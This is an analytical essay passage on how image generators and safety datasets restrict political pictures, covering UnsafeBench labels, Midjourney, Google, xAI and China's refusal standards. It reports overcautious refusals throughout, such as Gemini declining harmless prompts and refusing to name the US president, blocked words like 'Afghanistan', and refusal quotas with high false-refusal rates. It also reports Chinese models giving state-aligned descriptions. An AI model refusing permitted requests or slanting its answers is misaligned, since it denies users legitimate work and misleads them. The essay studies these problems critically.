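The worries behind these categories are real, since people use generated pictures to deceive voters and propagandists have long relied on images. Qu and colleagues point to the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature that circulates widely on the message board 4chan, and to organised hate campaigns that spread through memes. *Unsafe Diffusion* was partly about how easily someone could use Stable Diffusion to make new versions of such memes. In a release on the German science news service idw, Qu took a more careful position than a blanket ban on political pictures, saying there had to be "a trade-off between freedom and security of content" but favouring strict regulation to keep harmful images from spreading widely on mainstream platforms.

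These harms mostly fall under other categories, though. OpenAI's 2022 policy had one category for hate and another for deception, which covered major conspiracies and major geopolitical events. When an image fit several categories, UnsafeBench's annotators chose the main one. An antisemitic election poster could therefore go under "Hate" and a fabricated picture about the September 11 attacks under "Deception". The "Political" category would then largely contain images that broke the rules mainly because their content was political.

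A better defence is that some fakes fit none of the other categories. A fake photograph of a senator taking a bribe may contain nothing hateful or violent, and the deception category would not obviously cover it. The deception isn't visible in the image, so a researcher who wants a filter to catch such fakes needs a stand-in, such as a politician's face. This is a fair argument for detecting politicians, since a platform could then send the picture to a human reviewer or attach a notice that AI made it, but a weaker one for labelling the picture "unsafe", because most filters block images with that label.

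### From labels to filters

Qu and colleagues then built their own filter, PerspectiveVision, by training LLaVA on 80% of UnsafeBench. LLaVA had previously let most of the political images pass. The trained model scored 0.844 across all categories on the remaining images, whereas LLaVA had scored 0.549 on the full set before this training. Some of the improvement was a welcome gain in recognising self-harm and hate, but the training also taught the model to agree with the annotators about political images. The team released PerspectiveVision as an open-source tool.

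OpenAI could drop its definition by editing a web page, but that would not change a filter someone else had already trained on labels based on it. The filter would keep classifying images the same way until someone relabeled the pictures in the dataset and retrained it. The people running it may not know that anything needs to change, because it outputs only the word "unsafe" and a category.

Qu and colleagues partly addressed this by letting users of PerspectiveVision choose which categories count as unsafe. For each unsafe image, they trained the model to answer "unsafe" when its instructions listed the relevant category and "safe" when they listed only categories that did not apply. A website that wants to allow protest pictures can therefore leave "Political" out of the instructions, and the filter should let them through unless they break another rule. SafeVision also accepts a new policy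 without retraining. These are good designs, but an operator who installs the full list without considering whether political images should count as unsafe gets the 2022 rule by default.

Automated labelling makes it less likely that anyone will consider whether an image could hurt somebody. To build their first dataset, Xu and colleagues used a classifier to pick out candidate images from LAION-400M. They then asked four vision-language models whether each image fit a category's definition, and kept it only if all four said yes. Requiring unanimity reduces mistakes about what a picture shows, but no step in the process assesses whether the picture could cause harm. If the definition covers protests, a clear photograph of a peaceful protest qualifies as harmful content.

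Ethical-Lens uses the political category to control what an image generator produces. Before generation, a language model rewrites prompts it rates as mildly toxic and blocks those it rates as extreme. Afterwards, a classifier modelled on the one from *Unsafe Diffusion* checks the picture for five kinds of toxicity, including political toxicity. If it finds a problem, the system can edit the picture or make a new one. Cai and colleagues report that, with one version of Stable Diffusion, their system blocked 8.32% of requests, against 28.00% for DALL·E 3. Users will probably prefer fewer refusals, but someone whose prompt mentions America may get an altered picture instead. The researchers recommend telling users what the system has changed, which developers of commercial generators often fail to do. They also urge everyone who deploys an open-source image generator publicly to adopt Ethical-Lens,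 and they have put their models online for anyone to download.

Company researchers use the labels too. Ghosh, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), all at Amazon Web Services, built CompAgent, a system in which a language model chooses among several image-checking tools and then decides whether a picture complies with a written policy. When they tested it on UnsafeBench, that policy included OpenAI's 2022 definition of political content. CompAgent's overall F1 score of 0.76 was 10% better than the previous best, which they present as progress in checking compliance. On the political images, a higher score means closer agreement with three annotators who applied a rule that OpenAI had already abandoned.

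The evidence covers only papers and downloadable models. Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment, not an Amazon service. Two of SafeVision's authors work at Virtue AI, which sells AI security tools, and another works at Meta, but the paper does not show that either company uses the filter to block political pictures. None of the other papers identifies a commercial image generator that refuses a cartoon or a protest scene because of these labels. Developers rarely disclose what data they train their filters on, so this lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think that commercial generators don't refuse such images because of these labels.

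If a product used one of these filters, its users would have trouble finding anyone to complain to. The company could say it had installed a standard safety model, the researchers could say they had followed OpenAI's policy, and OpenAI could truthfully say it has no such rule.

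## Midjourney, Google and xAI: rules set by founders and executives

In March 2023, Midjourney's founder, David Holz, spoke to users about pictures of real people. "There's an argument to go full Disney or full Wild West," he said, and he called everything in between painful. Midjourney still chose a middle course and banned particular names. Google's rules were stricter until 2025, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started with few restrictions. OpenAI had published a definition of "political" on a web page, but users of the other three companies' products often learned the rules from a chat message or a failed prompt.

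### Xi Jinping

Midjourney banned pictures of China's president, Xi Jinping, in 2022, the year it released its generator. Few people outside its user base noticed until the following March, when Stanley-Becker and Harwell covered the ban in the Washington Post article *Trump, the Pope and Yoda*. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* describes a test in which a request for a photorealistic portrait of Biden among Disney characters worked, but the same request for Xi produced a message that the phrase "President Xi" was banned and that users who circumvented the filter could lose access.

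On Discord, the chat service where people used Midjourney, Holz defended the ban. According to Fox News' *AI image generator Midjourney bans deepfakes China Xi Jinping minimize drama*, he said he imposed it only after users abused the tool. He argued that political satire is taboo in China and could eventually endanger users there. He also said that Chinese people's access to the technology would do the world some good, whereas "random people" mocking Xi added very little, so access was "more important than your ability to generate satire".

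Sarah McLaughlin, a scholar at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free speech group, replied in Techdirt's *Midjourney CEO Says ‘Political Satire In China Is Pretty Not Okay’*. She objected mainly that the ban applied to everyone, including Americans, which made one state's limits on speech a worldwide rule. This also rewards repression, because a government with a large enough market and strict enough censorship gets protection from ridicule abroad. She asked whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, would be next. She also found Holz's concern for Chinese users paternalistic, since some of them might want to satirise their own government. A few months earlier, protesters in Chinese cities had held up blank sheets of paper to show what they could not say.

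McLaughlin compared Midjourney with the video-call company Zoom, which in 2020 shut down online memorials for the Tiananmen Square massacre held by users in Hong Kong and the United States. After criticism, Zoom said it would no longer base its policies outside mainland China on Chinese law. Midjourney would have found it harder to apply different rules by country, because most of its users' prompts and pictures appeared in public Discord channels, where someone in Shanghai could have seen a caricature made in Ohio. Holz's worry about danger therefore has some basis, but he could have banned pictures of Xi in the public channels and allowed them in private.

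The ban also did a poor job of protecting people in China. According to the longer version of the Post article, which Prasashan reposted, the prompt "president of China" still produced Xi's face, and a Taiwanese website explained how to mock him with Midjourney. Henry Ajder, a British AI researcher, told the Post that the ban would hamper Chinese activists inside and outside the country, and called it a double standard to protect Xi but not Western leaders.

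Midjourney had other hidden restrictions besides the one on Xi's name. Holz said the company had blocked "a bunch of words related to topics in different countries" after complaints from local users. He would not list them, again to avoid "drama". Users reported that "Afghanistan", "Afghan" and "Afghani" did not work, which would have stopped an aid group from illustrating a leaflet about Afghan refugees. Relying on complaints let local users shape the rules, but a government's supporters can complain as easily as the people it persecutes. Without a list, nobody outside the company could check whose complaints had succeeded.

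No outside investor could overrule Holz. In a February 2023 court filing, Midjourney's lawyers stated that he was the only person with a financial interest in the company, which had more than 13 million members by then. Holz wrote that money did not motivate the Xi ban. McLaughlin was sceptical, pointing out that the policy benefited Holz's business. Neither gave figures for Midjourney's Chinese revenue, so Holz's motive remains unclear.

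### Trump and Biden

Midjourney restricted some pictures of American politicians well before it banned them by name. In April 2023, the writer Tim Boucher made many pictures of Donald Trump leaping off a courtroom table. By July the same prompt produced a warning, as did one for Biden in a hospital gown. Boucher (2023) thought the warning was most likely based on a rule against "disrespectful, harmful, misleading" portrayals of public figures, but the message did not make this clear. *AI generated images on Midjourney show Donald Trump as president* (2024), Gamestartup's copy of a Slate article, reports that in June Midjourney's guidelines also began to forbid images for political campaigns or attempts to influence an election.

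In February 2024, Holz told users that the company was close to blocking pictures of Biden and Trump for the next twelve months. "We'll probably just hammer it and not say anything," he said, according to a Bloomberg report that Boucher quotes. Early in March, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse and disinformation, ranked Midjourney worst of four generators at stopping election fakes in a published report. Midjourney had the block in place by March 13. Since Holz had discussed it a month before, the report may have affected the timing more than the decision.

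Holz told the few hundred users at his weekly online "office hours" about the block and described it as temporary. But PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Trump and Biden Ahead of Election* found no official announcement, and O'Brien reported that users complained Midjourney had not explained the change properly. Days earlier, the generator had accepted "joe biden eating ice cream". After the block, a request for Trump and Biden shaking hands at the beach triggered a warning. A second attempt triggered an "abuse alert", so a user who tried again because they thought the first refusal was a glitch could look like an offender.

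Explaining the ban, Holz told users, "I don't really care about political speech," and added that he did not want to spend all his time policing it. Nover, in *Midjourney quiets down politics*, took this to mean that the company was avoiding decisions about which political speech was acceptable. That is probably right, since Midjourney's website listed 11 employees, and blocking two names takes far less work than deciding whether thousands of pictures are jokes, adverts or frauds. A blanket ban also prevents staff from favouring the jokes they like.

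Holz gave a good reason to doubt that the block would achieve much. He warned that people who really wanted to make deepfakes would find other models, which they could train on a particular person and which would work better than Midjourney. If so, the block mainly affected casual users, who were also the most likely to be joking.

Midjourney applied the same rule to both candidates, but a prompt that left out their names could still produce pictures of one and not the other. In July 2024 the Slate writer repeatedly asked Midjourney for the president of the United States and got 16 pictures, 15 of Trump and one of Barack Obama. None showed Biden, who was president. Slate suggested an innocent explanation, that the web is full of photographs of Trump next to the word "president". Biden dropped out of the race later that month, so the list of names needed updating.

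By then, the refusal message stated that the Midjourney "community" had voted to block the two names during election season. The reports from February and March describe Holz telling users what he planned to do, not asking them to decide. Users may have voted on Discord at some point, but the message gave no date, question or result. It also sits awkwardly with Midjourney's own guidelines, which told users in 2023, "We are not a democracy." (The current version says much the same about the company's decision-making, but adds that it takes feedback on moderation very seriously.)

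### Midjourney's rule in 2026

Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* still forbid campaign images and any picture meant to sway an election. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded the same clause on May 11, 2026, in *Prohibition on Election and Political Campaign Content*. ConductAtlas notes that Midjourney doesn't define "political campaigns" or "influence the outcome of an election", so the status of journalism and satire is unclear.

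Read literally, the clause is stricter than OpenAI's current rule on campaigning, which depends on whether the messages are "scaled". A volunteer's single poster for a council candidate counts as an image for a political campaign, however few people see it. An editorial cartoon published the week before a vote may well be an attempt to influence the outcome, as editorial cartoons often are. The clause probably allows a picture of a president in a history book.

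Another clause, in the section on adult and offensive content, bars "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures", even if they mislead no one. This resembles the British film censors' objection to scenes that lowered the public's opinion of prominent people, and it could cover most caricature. Both clauses also apply to private images, so a user can break the rules by making a rude picture of a senator, even without publishing it.

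The guidelines name no politicians, so readers can't tell from them whether Midjourney still blocks Xi, or whether its block on Trump and Biden ended with the 2024 election, as the refusal message implied it would. Testing prompts would not settle what is allowed either, because Midjourney warns that a prompt that gets past its filters may still break the rules. It also reserves the right to punish users who violate the "spirit" of the guidelines without breaking a stated rule.

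According to ConductAtlas, the guidelines do not commit Midjourney to any particular appeals process for users who lose an account this way. In 2023 users could appeal a blocked prompt, but by Boucher's account the appeal went to another automated check. When he pressed the button to notify the developers instead, he got a message that his prompt had expired. That is one annoyed user's experience from three years ago, and the process may have improved since. Higgins did not report having any similar way to appeal or notify the developers after he lost his account.

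### Google

Google's restrictions began with a failure that had little to do with elections. In February 2024 its chatbot, Gemini, drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, and Google stopped it from making pictures of people at all. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, wrote in a company blog post that Google had tuned the product to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He added that the model had become more cautious than Google intended and had refused some harmless prompts. Midjourney never published anything comparable about the words it blocked.

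The pause covered politicians only because it covered people in general. Google had a separate and very broad restriction on politics, announced in December 2023 as a precaution before the next year's elections. When the Slate writer asked Gemini who the president of the United States was, it replied, "I can't help with responses on elections and political figures right now," and suggested a Google search. The refusal at least named the restricted category, but it withheld a fact that any newspaper would print and that Google's own search engine would supply.

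In late August 2024, Google began to allow pictures of people again, at first for paying customers. It still excluded photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals. As with OpenAI's DALL·E 3, this ruled out politicians because they were recognisable people, whether or not the picture was political. A user who was refused a picture of Biden in spring 2024 could have run into either the pause on people or the election restriction, which had quite different justifications.

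By October 2025 Google had largely reversed this. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, at Columbia University, had found Gemini to be among the most restrictive generators it tested. After a new release that month, Gemini would make realistic images of Trump, Biden, Musk, Taylor Swift and the New York mayoral candidate Andrew Cuomo. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports the tests and concludes that Google "seems to have shifted its policy". The article quotes OpenAI on the difference between ChatGPT and Sora but gives no explanation from Google.

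Google could make this change without changing its published rules. The December 2024 version of its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids users to deceive others by impersonating someone or by making misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes. It allows exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. A picture of Trump at a protest did not break this policy in 2024, when Gemini would not draw it, or in late 2025, when it would. The policy is better drafted than Midjourney's clause because it targets deception and allows exceptions for art. But the limit most users encountered was in the product, and Google could change it with a software release.

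Competition is a plausible reason for the change. OpenAI had lifted its own block on politicians seven months earlier, and a company whose generator refuses pictures that its main rival makes will lose some customers. CJR suggests that Google was also influenced by politicians making these images themselves. Cuomo's first advert of the general election used AI to show him driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. Trump and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, were posting AI videos that mocked their opponents. Companies find it harder to call such material too dangerous for the public when candidates are publishing it. This made Google's decision easier to defend, but it doesn't show why Google made it.

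### xAI

In August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election, xAI added an image generator to Grok, its chatbot on Musk's social network, X. The generator had few limits on images of politicians. In a test by NPR, it made pictures of Trump and Kamala Harris holding firearms and of people stuffing ballot drop boxes, according to Michigan Public (2024). ChatGPT refused the ballot-box request on the grounds that the picture might promote or depict election fraud, according to a second Michigan Public report (2024).

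Permissiveness was almost the selling point of xAI's product, and it was consistent with Musk's earlier decisions to remove guardrails and cut back moderation at X. Conviction therefore explains xAI's decision better than it explains Google's. The decision also made commercial sense, because a newcomer to a crowded market could offer pictures that users couldn't get from ChatGPT or Gemini.

Musk also had a stake in the election, having endorsed Trump a month before the launch, and he controlled both the generator and the network on which people would post its images. An owner in that position could do a lot of damage with a selective rule, such as one that protected his own candidate from ridicule. A generator that depicts everyone leaves less room for such favouritism. In the Tow Center's tests a year later, Grok accepted requests to depict all 15 public figures, including both Musk's allies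 and his opponents. But Grok's openness did not address realistic pictures of ballot fraud, which can mislead voters regardless of who is in them.

xAI did tighten the rules for pictures of real people in January 2026, but for a different reason. Users had been getting Grok to undress people in photographs, most of them women and some of them children, and posting the results on X. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. X first limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. It then announced that the account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and that X would block users from generating such pictures in places where they were illegal.

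Neither measure concerned politics. A senator received the same protection as a schoolteacher, against the same kind of picture, and nothing in the January announcement would have stopped the pictures of armed candidates or stuffed ballot boxes. The measures did affect some political pictures. Anyone who wanted to make a political joke through Grok's account on X now had to pay, which also made users easier to trace. Cartoonists have long mocked ministers by drawing them in bathing costumes, and the new rule would block that joke if it started from a photograph, though this seems a minor loss for the sake of stopping sexual abuse.

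### What moved the companies

The table lists the main decisions. Its last column is a judgment based on timing and public statements, because none of the companies has released its internal discussions.

| Decision | How users or the public learned of it | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney bans Xi, 2022 | Holz's Discord messages and refusals | Holz's own view of China, possibly with commercial interest |
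| Midjourney blocks Trump and Biden, March 2024 | Holz's office hours and refusals | The cost of judging political pictures, hurried by bad publicity |
| Google pauses pictures of people, February 2024 | Company statement and signed blog post | Press and public ridicule |
| Google allows realistic politicians, October 2025 | Outside tests | Probably competition |
| xAI launches with few limits, August 2024 | Product release and press tests | Musk's views and competition |
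| xAI restricts revealing pictures, January 2026 | Statement from X | Legal risk and public anger |

Bad publicity mostly pushed these companies towards restriction. Google's pause is a partial exception, since many of its critics thought the company had been too sensitive, but it still responded by refusing more. Companies tend to relax their rules later and more quietly, after a rival has already taken the risk.

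Companies' formal promises were a poor guide to what their image generators allowed. In February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Gadgetblog's *Midjourney is creating Donald Trump pictures when asked for images*, a repost of an Engadget article, lists Google and X among the signatories and notes that Midjourney was absent. A month later, Midjourney blocked the names of both presidential candidates. In August, X began offering a generator that would draw those candidates with guns. X had signed as a social network and xAI was then a separate company, so X may not have technically broken the accord, but Musk controlled both companies.

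## China: political limits written into law

The Chinese government lists the political content that generators must not produce, and a national standard sets the share of forbidden questions that a model must refuse. Developers in China therefore have to guess less about what the authorities will tolerate than Midjourney's founder did when the company banned pictures of Xi Jinping.

### The 2023 measures

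The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. They cover services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but not organisations that develop models without offering them to that public.

Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve ideals that includes patriotism, harmony and democracy. It forbids content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. The same clause covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false, harmful information.

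Other articles make providers answerable for what users do with their services. Article 9 gives providers the legal responsibilities of a content producer. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law with its service, and keep records. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, published by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), counts 611 registered services and 306 apps by November 2025.

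The measures also require training data to come from lawful sources. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) points out that this excludes material the authorities have censored.

Penalties for forbidden content alone would push a company to refuse anything doubtful. Unusually, the technical rules limit that too.

### Thirty-one risks and four numbers

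TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, turned the legal categories into tests. It published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) as a technical document in February 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025.

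Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight come under "core socialist values" and repeat Article 4 almost word for word. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial violations, seven other people's rights, and two the reliability of services in fields such as medicine. A caricature of a minister could fall under several of the listed risks, which include harm to the national image, unauthorised use of a likeness, and defamation of someone's reputation or honour.

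The main figures are the same in both versions:

| What the provider prepares | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library, updated weekly | 10,000 keywords | None |
| Questions for testing generated content, updated monthly | 2,000 | At least 90% of 1,000 sampled outputs contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Refuses at least 95% of 300 sampled questions |
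| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | Refuses at most 5% of 300 sampled questions |

The 2025 version adds that the question banks must cover every kind of output the service produces, including images. A company with an image generator must therefore include both forbidden and permitted image requests in its banks.

The permitted questions in the last row must include at least 20 on each of several subjects, among them China's political system, its history, its ethnic groups and its "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by refusing to discuss China at all. OpenAI has measured needless refusals by its 4o image generator but has not promised to keep them below a fixed rate.

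A model can meet the 5% limit and still wrongly refuse many requests. If 2% of 10,000 requests were forbidden, a model that refused 95% of those and 5% of the rest would correctly refuse 190 requests and wrongly refuse 490, so 72% of its refusals would be mistakes. The provider or its contractor also writes the questions used to measure these rates. A company could fill the bank of questions to be refused with calls to overthrow the government, fill the bank of questions to be answered with ones about rivers and dynasties, and leave satire of a provincial official out of both.

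Under the written rule on refusals, providers must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. A companion set of test prompts, released in 2024 by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardisation Institute, suggests that refusals are much broader in practice. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that the Australian government set up and partly funds, quotes several of the prompts. One asks how to plan a peaceful demonstration, and another asks how citizens can criticise policy without breaking the law. Neither is obviously extreme, but the test set classifies both as violations of socialist values.

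### Explicit numbers, secret words

On paper, this rulebook is more explicit than Western developers' policies. Midjourney doesn't define "political campaigns", and OpenAI's "Political" row has no definition, no stated number of prompts and no pass mark. A Chinese developer knows how many forbidden answers its model may give in a test. Some developers also had a chance to influence that limit, since Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Kuaishou and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

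"GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so the numbers are less binding than they look. ASPI presents the question banks and pass marks as obligations, but the sizes of the banks, the sampling and the two refusal rates appear in an appendix labelled "for reference". In the 2024 document, the pass marks were mandatory and most of the sizes were recommendations. The 90% mark for generated content remains in the main text of the new standard. Since the standard exists partly to support the filing process, a company that wants to register has good reason to meet the figures in the appendix too. The standard's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the stricter measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry.

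In 2024, TC260 told providers to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 version replaces these thresholds with "many times" and "a certain number of times", and leaves each provider to set and announce the limit.

The wording creates more uncertainty, because neither document explains what harms the national image, and the category of "other content prohibited by laws" depends on the rest of Chinese law. The standard asks for at least 200 keywords for each of the eight core-values risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination, which comes to 2,500. Each company chooses the other 7,500 of the required 10,000. Two generators can therefore meet the same standard but refuse different pictures. Companies don't publish their keyword libraries, according to CEIAS, so users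 can't look up why a picture was refused.

Providers must accept complaints from users and the public, and must set rules and a time limit for handling them. Midjourney promises less in its guidelines. But the standard doesn't set a maximum for that time limit, or require providers to generate a refused picture when a complaint succeeds. People can also use the complaint channel to report pictures that the generator has made.

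### "British government"

Chinese image generators were refusing political prompts before these rules existed. Baidu released a demo of its generator ERNIE-ViLG in late August 2022, almost a year before the Interim Measures took effect. MIT Technology Review tried it and reported the results in *There's no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI*.

In tests, Baidu's image generator rejected the names of Xi Jinping and Mao Zedong, "revolution", and "climb walls", a Chinese expression for getting round the country's internet blocks. It accepted "democracy" and "government" alone but rejected "democracy Middle East" and "British government". The Decoder's *China’s Baidu blocks political content for its image AI* reports that it could also reject prompts with the Chinese flag. Baidu was evidently trying to block more than criticism of the Chinese state, since a picture of the British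 government does that state no harm and a picture of the Chinese flag is more likely to be patriotic than critical.

Baidu also blocked the name of its own chief executive, Robin Li. Chinese internet companies typically build their blocklists from both government instructions and their own decisions, and blocking Li's name was probably Baidu's decision. Users got the same refusal for his name as for Xi's.

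At first, the demo showed users a message that it had found "sensitive words". By September 12 the message had changed to one stating that the content did not meet "relevant rules". Baidu had not published a policy identifying these rules, and it declined to comment. OpenAI had a public policy at the time, though it was about as restrictive on paper.

Later tests of other products found much the same. In 2024, Kuaishou's video generator Kling returned errors for prompts about Xi, the Tiananmen protests and "Democracy in China", according to Digital Watch's *China’s new video-generating AI faces limitations due to political censorship*. Engineers told the magazine Initium Media that they have to keep blocking new allusions as they appear. In one example that ASPI repeats, Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot ended the conversation when someone asked it to draw a yellow bear in a red shirt. The bear is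 Winnie-the-Pooh, whom Chinese internet users have long used to mock Xi, though a child might ask for the same picture with no political intent.

Journalists ran these spot checks with a handful of prompts each and did not count how often a permitted request failed. Systematic tests of political prompts on the newer generators are hard to find. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 tends to block requests outright instead of rewriting them, but that doesn't show which political requests it blocks. Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Tencent's Hunyuan seem to have had no such test in 2026. Researchers have paid far more attention to Chinese models that describe pictures than to those that generate them.

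### How Chinese models describe a protest

ASPI gave models 160 photographs on 12 sensitive topics, including the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong, Taiwan and the Party leadership, plus three control groups of images that it expected to be uncontroversial. It asked each model, in English and in both simplified and traditional Chinese, to describe every picture and explain its likely meaning. Simplified characters are standard in mainland China, and traditional ones in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

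The researchers also ran two of the Chinese models through different hosting companies, which helps separate the effects of a company's outer filter from those of the model itself. On Alibaba's own international cloud service, Qwen3 VL responded to fewer than 30% of the sensitive pictures. Most failures were error messages about "inappropriate content" in the input or the output. On Zhipu AI's own service, the company's GLM model returned blank responses for every picture of Party leaders or Uyghur protests.

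One group of control pictures showed protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches and the Indian farmers' protest of 2020. Qwen unexpectedly responded to only 85% of this group on Alibaba's service, but it responded to every control picture on an American host. Alibaba's filter apparently treats a crowd with banners as sensitive whatever the protest is about. OpenAI's 2022 definition similarly listed protests without specifying which ones.

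Some models answered nearly every prompt but left out information. Ernie, for example, rarely mentioned the protesters' demands or the crackdown when it described pictures of Tiananmen. ASPI also found that ChatGPT used a fair amount of cautious language about sensitive pictures, so caution alone isn't proof of state censorship.

### When the weights leave China

The Interim Measures don't apply to a hobbyist in Lisbon who downloads an open-weight model and runs it without the developer's filters. Any remaining limits must be in the weights, and come from the choice of training data or from later training.

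ASPI's results suggest that some do remain. On the American host, GLM answered almost everything, so nearly all its refusals had come from the service around it. Qwen answered 98% of English prompts, but 80% of the sensitive ones in simplified Chinese and 65% in traditional. These refusals were explicit replies from the model, not error messages. The language of the request made less difference on that host than the move away from Alibaba's own service.

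Text models show a similar mixture. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) gave 19 models statements critical of China that are common in mainstream Western reporting, and compared their compliance with that for harmless claims. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts before the model could answer. These blocks can explain at most 27.5 points of Kimi's 64-point drop in compliance, so more than half of the drop must have another cause, presumably the model's training. Ten of the 19 models showed a drop of less than 10 points.

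In the largest study of open-weight models, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven Chinese models and two Western ones on 200 sensitive images and some variations, for 21,708 trials in all. They counted refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning descriptions that advance the official account, such as calling the tanks near Tiananmen in 1989 a "military parade".

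| Share of responses | State-aligned framing | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, prompts in Chinese | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Chinese models, prompts in English | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Western models, prompts in Chinese | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Western models, prompts in English | 1.6% | 3.6% |

The Western models, made by Meta and Mistral, also gave answers closer to Beijing's account when prompted in Chinese. The companies probably did not intend this. The simplest explanation is that decades of censorship have shaped the Chinese text that everyone trains on.

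Across four generations of Qwen, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%, while state-aligned framing rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. A user who gets a refusal can look elsewhere, but a fluent wrong answer gives them no sign that they should. These figures come from one company's models, which also changed in size and design between generations.

The evidence for a gap between Chinese and Western models is weaker. In the main scoring, done by a language model, Chinese models were 3.2 times as likely as Western ones to use state-aligned framing. The ratio was about 1.6 when a second language model or a panel of three human experts did the scoring, and with only nine models the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The experts also agreed with one another much less about framing than about refusals. The evidence for an effect of the prompt's language is stronger,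 since the effect appeared in all nine models whichever language model did the scoring.

None of this shows what a downloaded image generator will draw. Downloading removes the outer filter, as it does with text. But the standard tells providers to filter images as well as text before training, and the resulting gaps would remain, so a model may draw the man in front of the tanks badly. Owners can fill such gaps by training the model further. The American company Perplexity did this with text in 2025, when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer the questions that R1 had avoided.

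In practice, many people never run a model's weights themselves. The Chinese start-up Sand AI released its video model Magi-1 openly, under a licence that allowed pictures of Xi, the Tank Man and Taiwan's flag. But running the model takes between four and eight high-end Nvidia chips, so most people use the company's website, the only affordable version. TechCrunch found that the website rejected those pictures, according to All Global News' *Chinese AI Video Startup Blocks Sensitive Images*.

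China's limits may also reach products with no Chinese developer. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that ten chat models, most of them American, refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for other countries. Sarah McLaughlin warned of this kind of reward for repression in discussing Midjourney's ban on images of Xi.

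### What human censors removed

The best-known study of Chinese censorship found that censors allowed criticism of the government but silenced collective expression. ERNIE-ViLG's blocks on leaders' names fit the more usual view, that the state does not tolerate criticism. For the study, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts built software that collected posts from 1,382 Chinese social media sites in the first half of 2011, before censors could reach them, and later checked which had been removed. The censors, mostly employees of the sites, removed about 13% of posts overall.

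The researchers followed 85 topics and found 87 bursts, moments when posting on a topic suddenly jumped. They compared the rate at which posts were removed during each burst with the topic's usual rate. When the burst concerned an event that could bring people together offline, such as a protest, the removal rate rose by 27 percentage points on average. It fell by 1 point for bursts about government policy and by 4 points for other news. Posts attacking the one-child policy mostly survived, but posts about a rush to buy salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident did not, though they had little to do with the government, because crowds were already forming in shops. During such events the censors removed posts that supported the government as well as posts that criticized it.

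That study was observational, so something else about the posts could have explained the pattern. The same three researchers tested this with an experiment in 2014. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites, wrote about 1,200 posts and assigned them at random. Posts about collective action events were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to disappear, while criticism of the government made no clear difference. Many sites also used software to hold posts for review before publication. The software seemed to rely on keywords, and it caught posts supporting the government at least as often as posts criticizing it.

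Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky objected in 2019 that the government had asked for some of the uncensored criticism through public consultations on new policies. Uninvited criticism may therefore have been more likely to be censored than the 2013 study implied. That study's data also predate Xi's rule, and censorship has tightened since.

The tests of AI products partly match the finding about collective action. Alibaba's filter blocks pictures of foreign protests, and the official test set treats a question about a peaceful demonstration as a violation. But generators are also strict about leaders, whom the human censors of 2011 often let people criticise. Timing is probably part of the reason. A site employee in 2011 could leave a rude post up and remove it later if a crowd began to gather. A generator has to allow or refuse a picture before it exists, when nobody can know whether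 one person or a million will see it. In this respect generators are more like the software that held posts for review, and they make the same sort of mistake.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Roberts later sorted the methods of censorship into three kinds in *Censored* (2018). Fear deters people by threatening punishment, so it works only if they know about the threat. Friction makes information take more time, money or effort to reach, as when a site loads slowly or a search leaves out a result. Flooding buries unwelcome information under other material. King, Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017 that people working for the Chinese government fabricate about 448 million social media posts a year, most of them cheerful and meant to distract.

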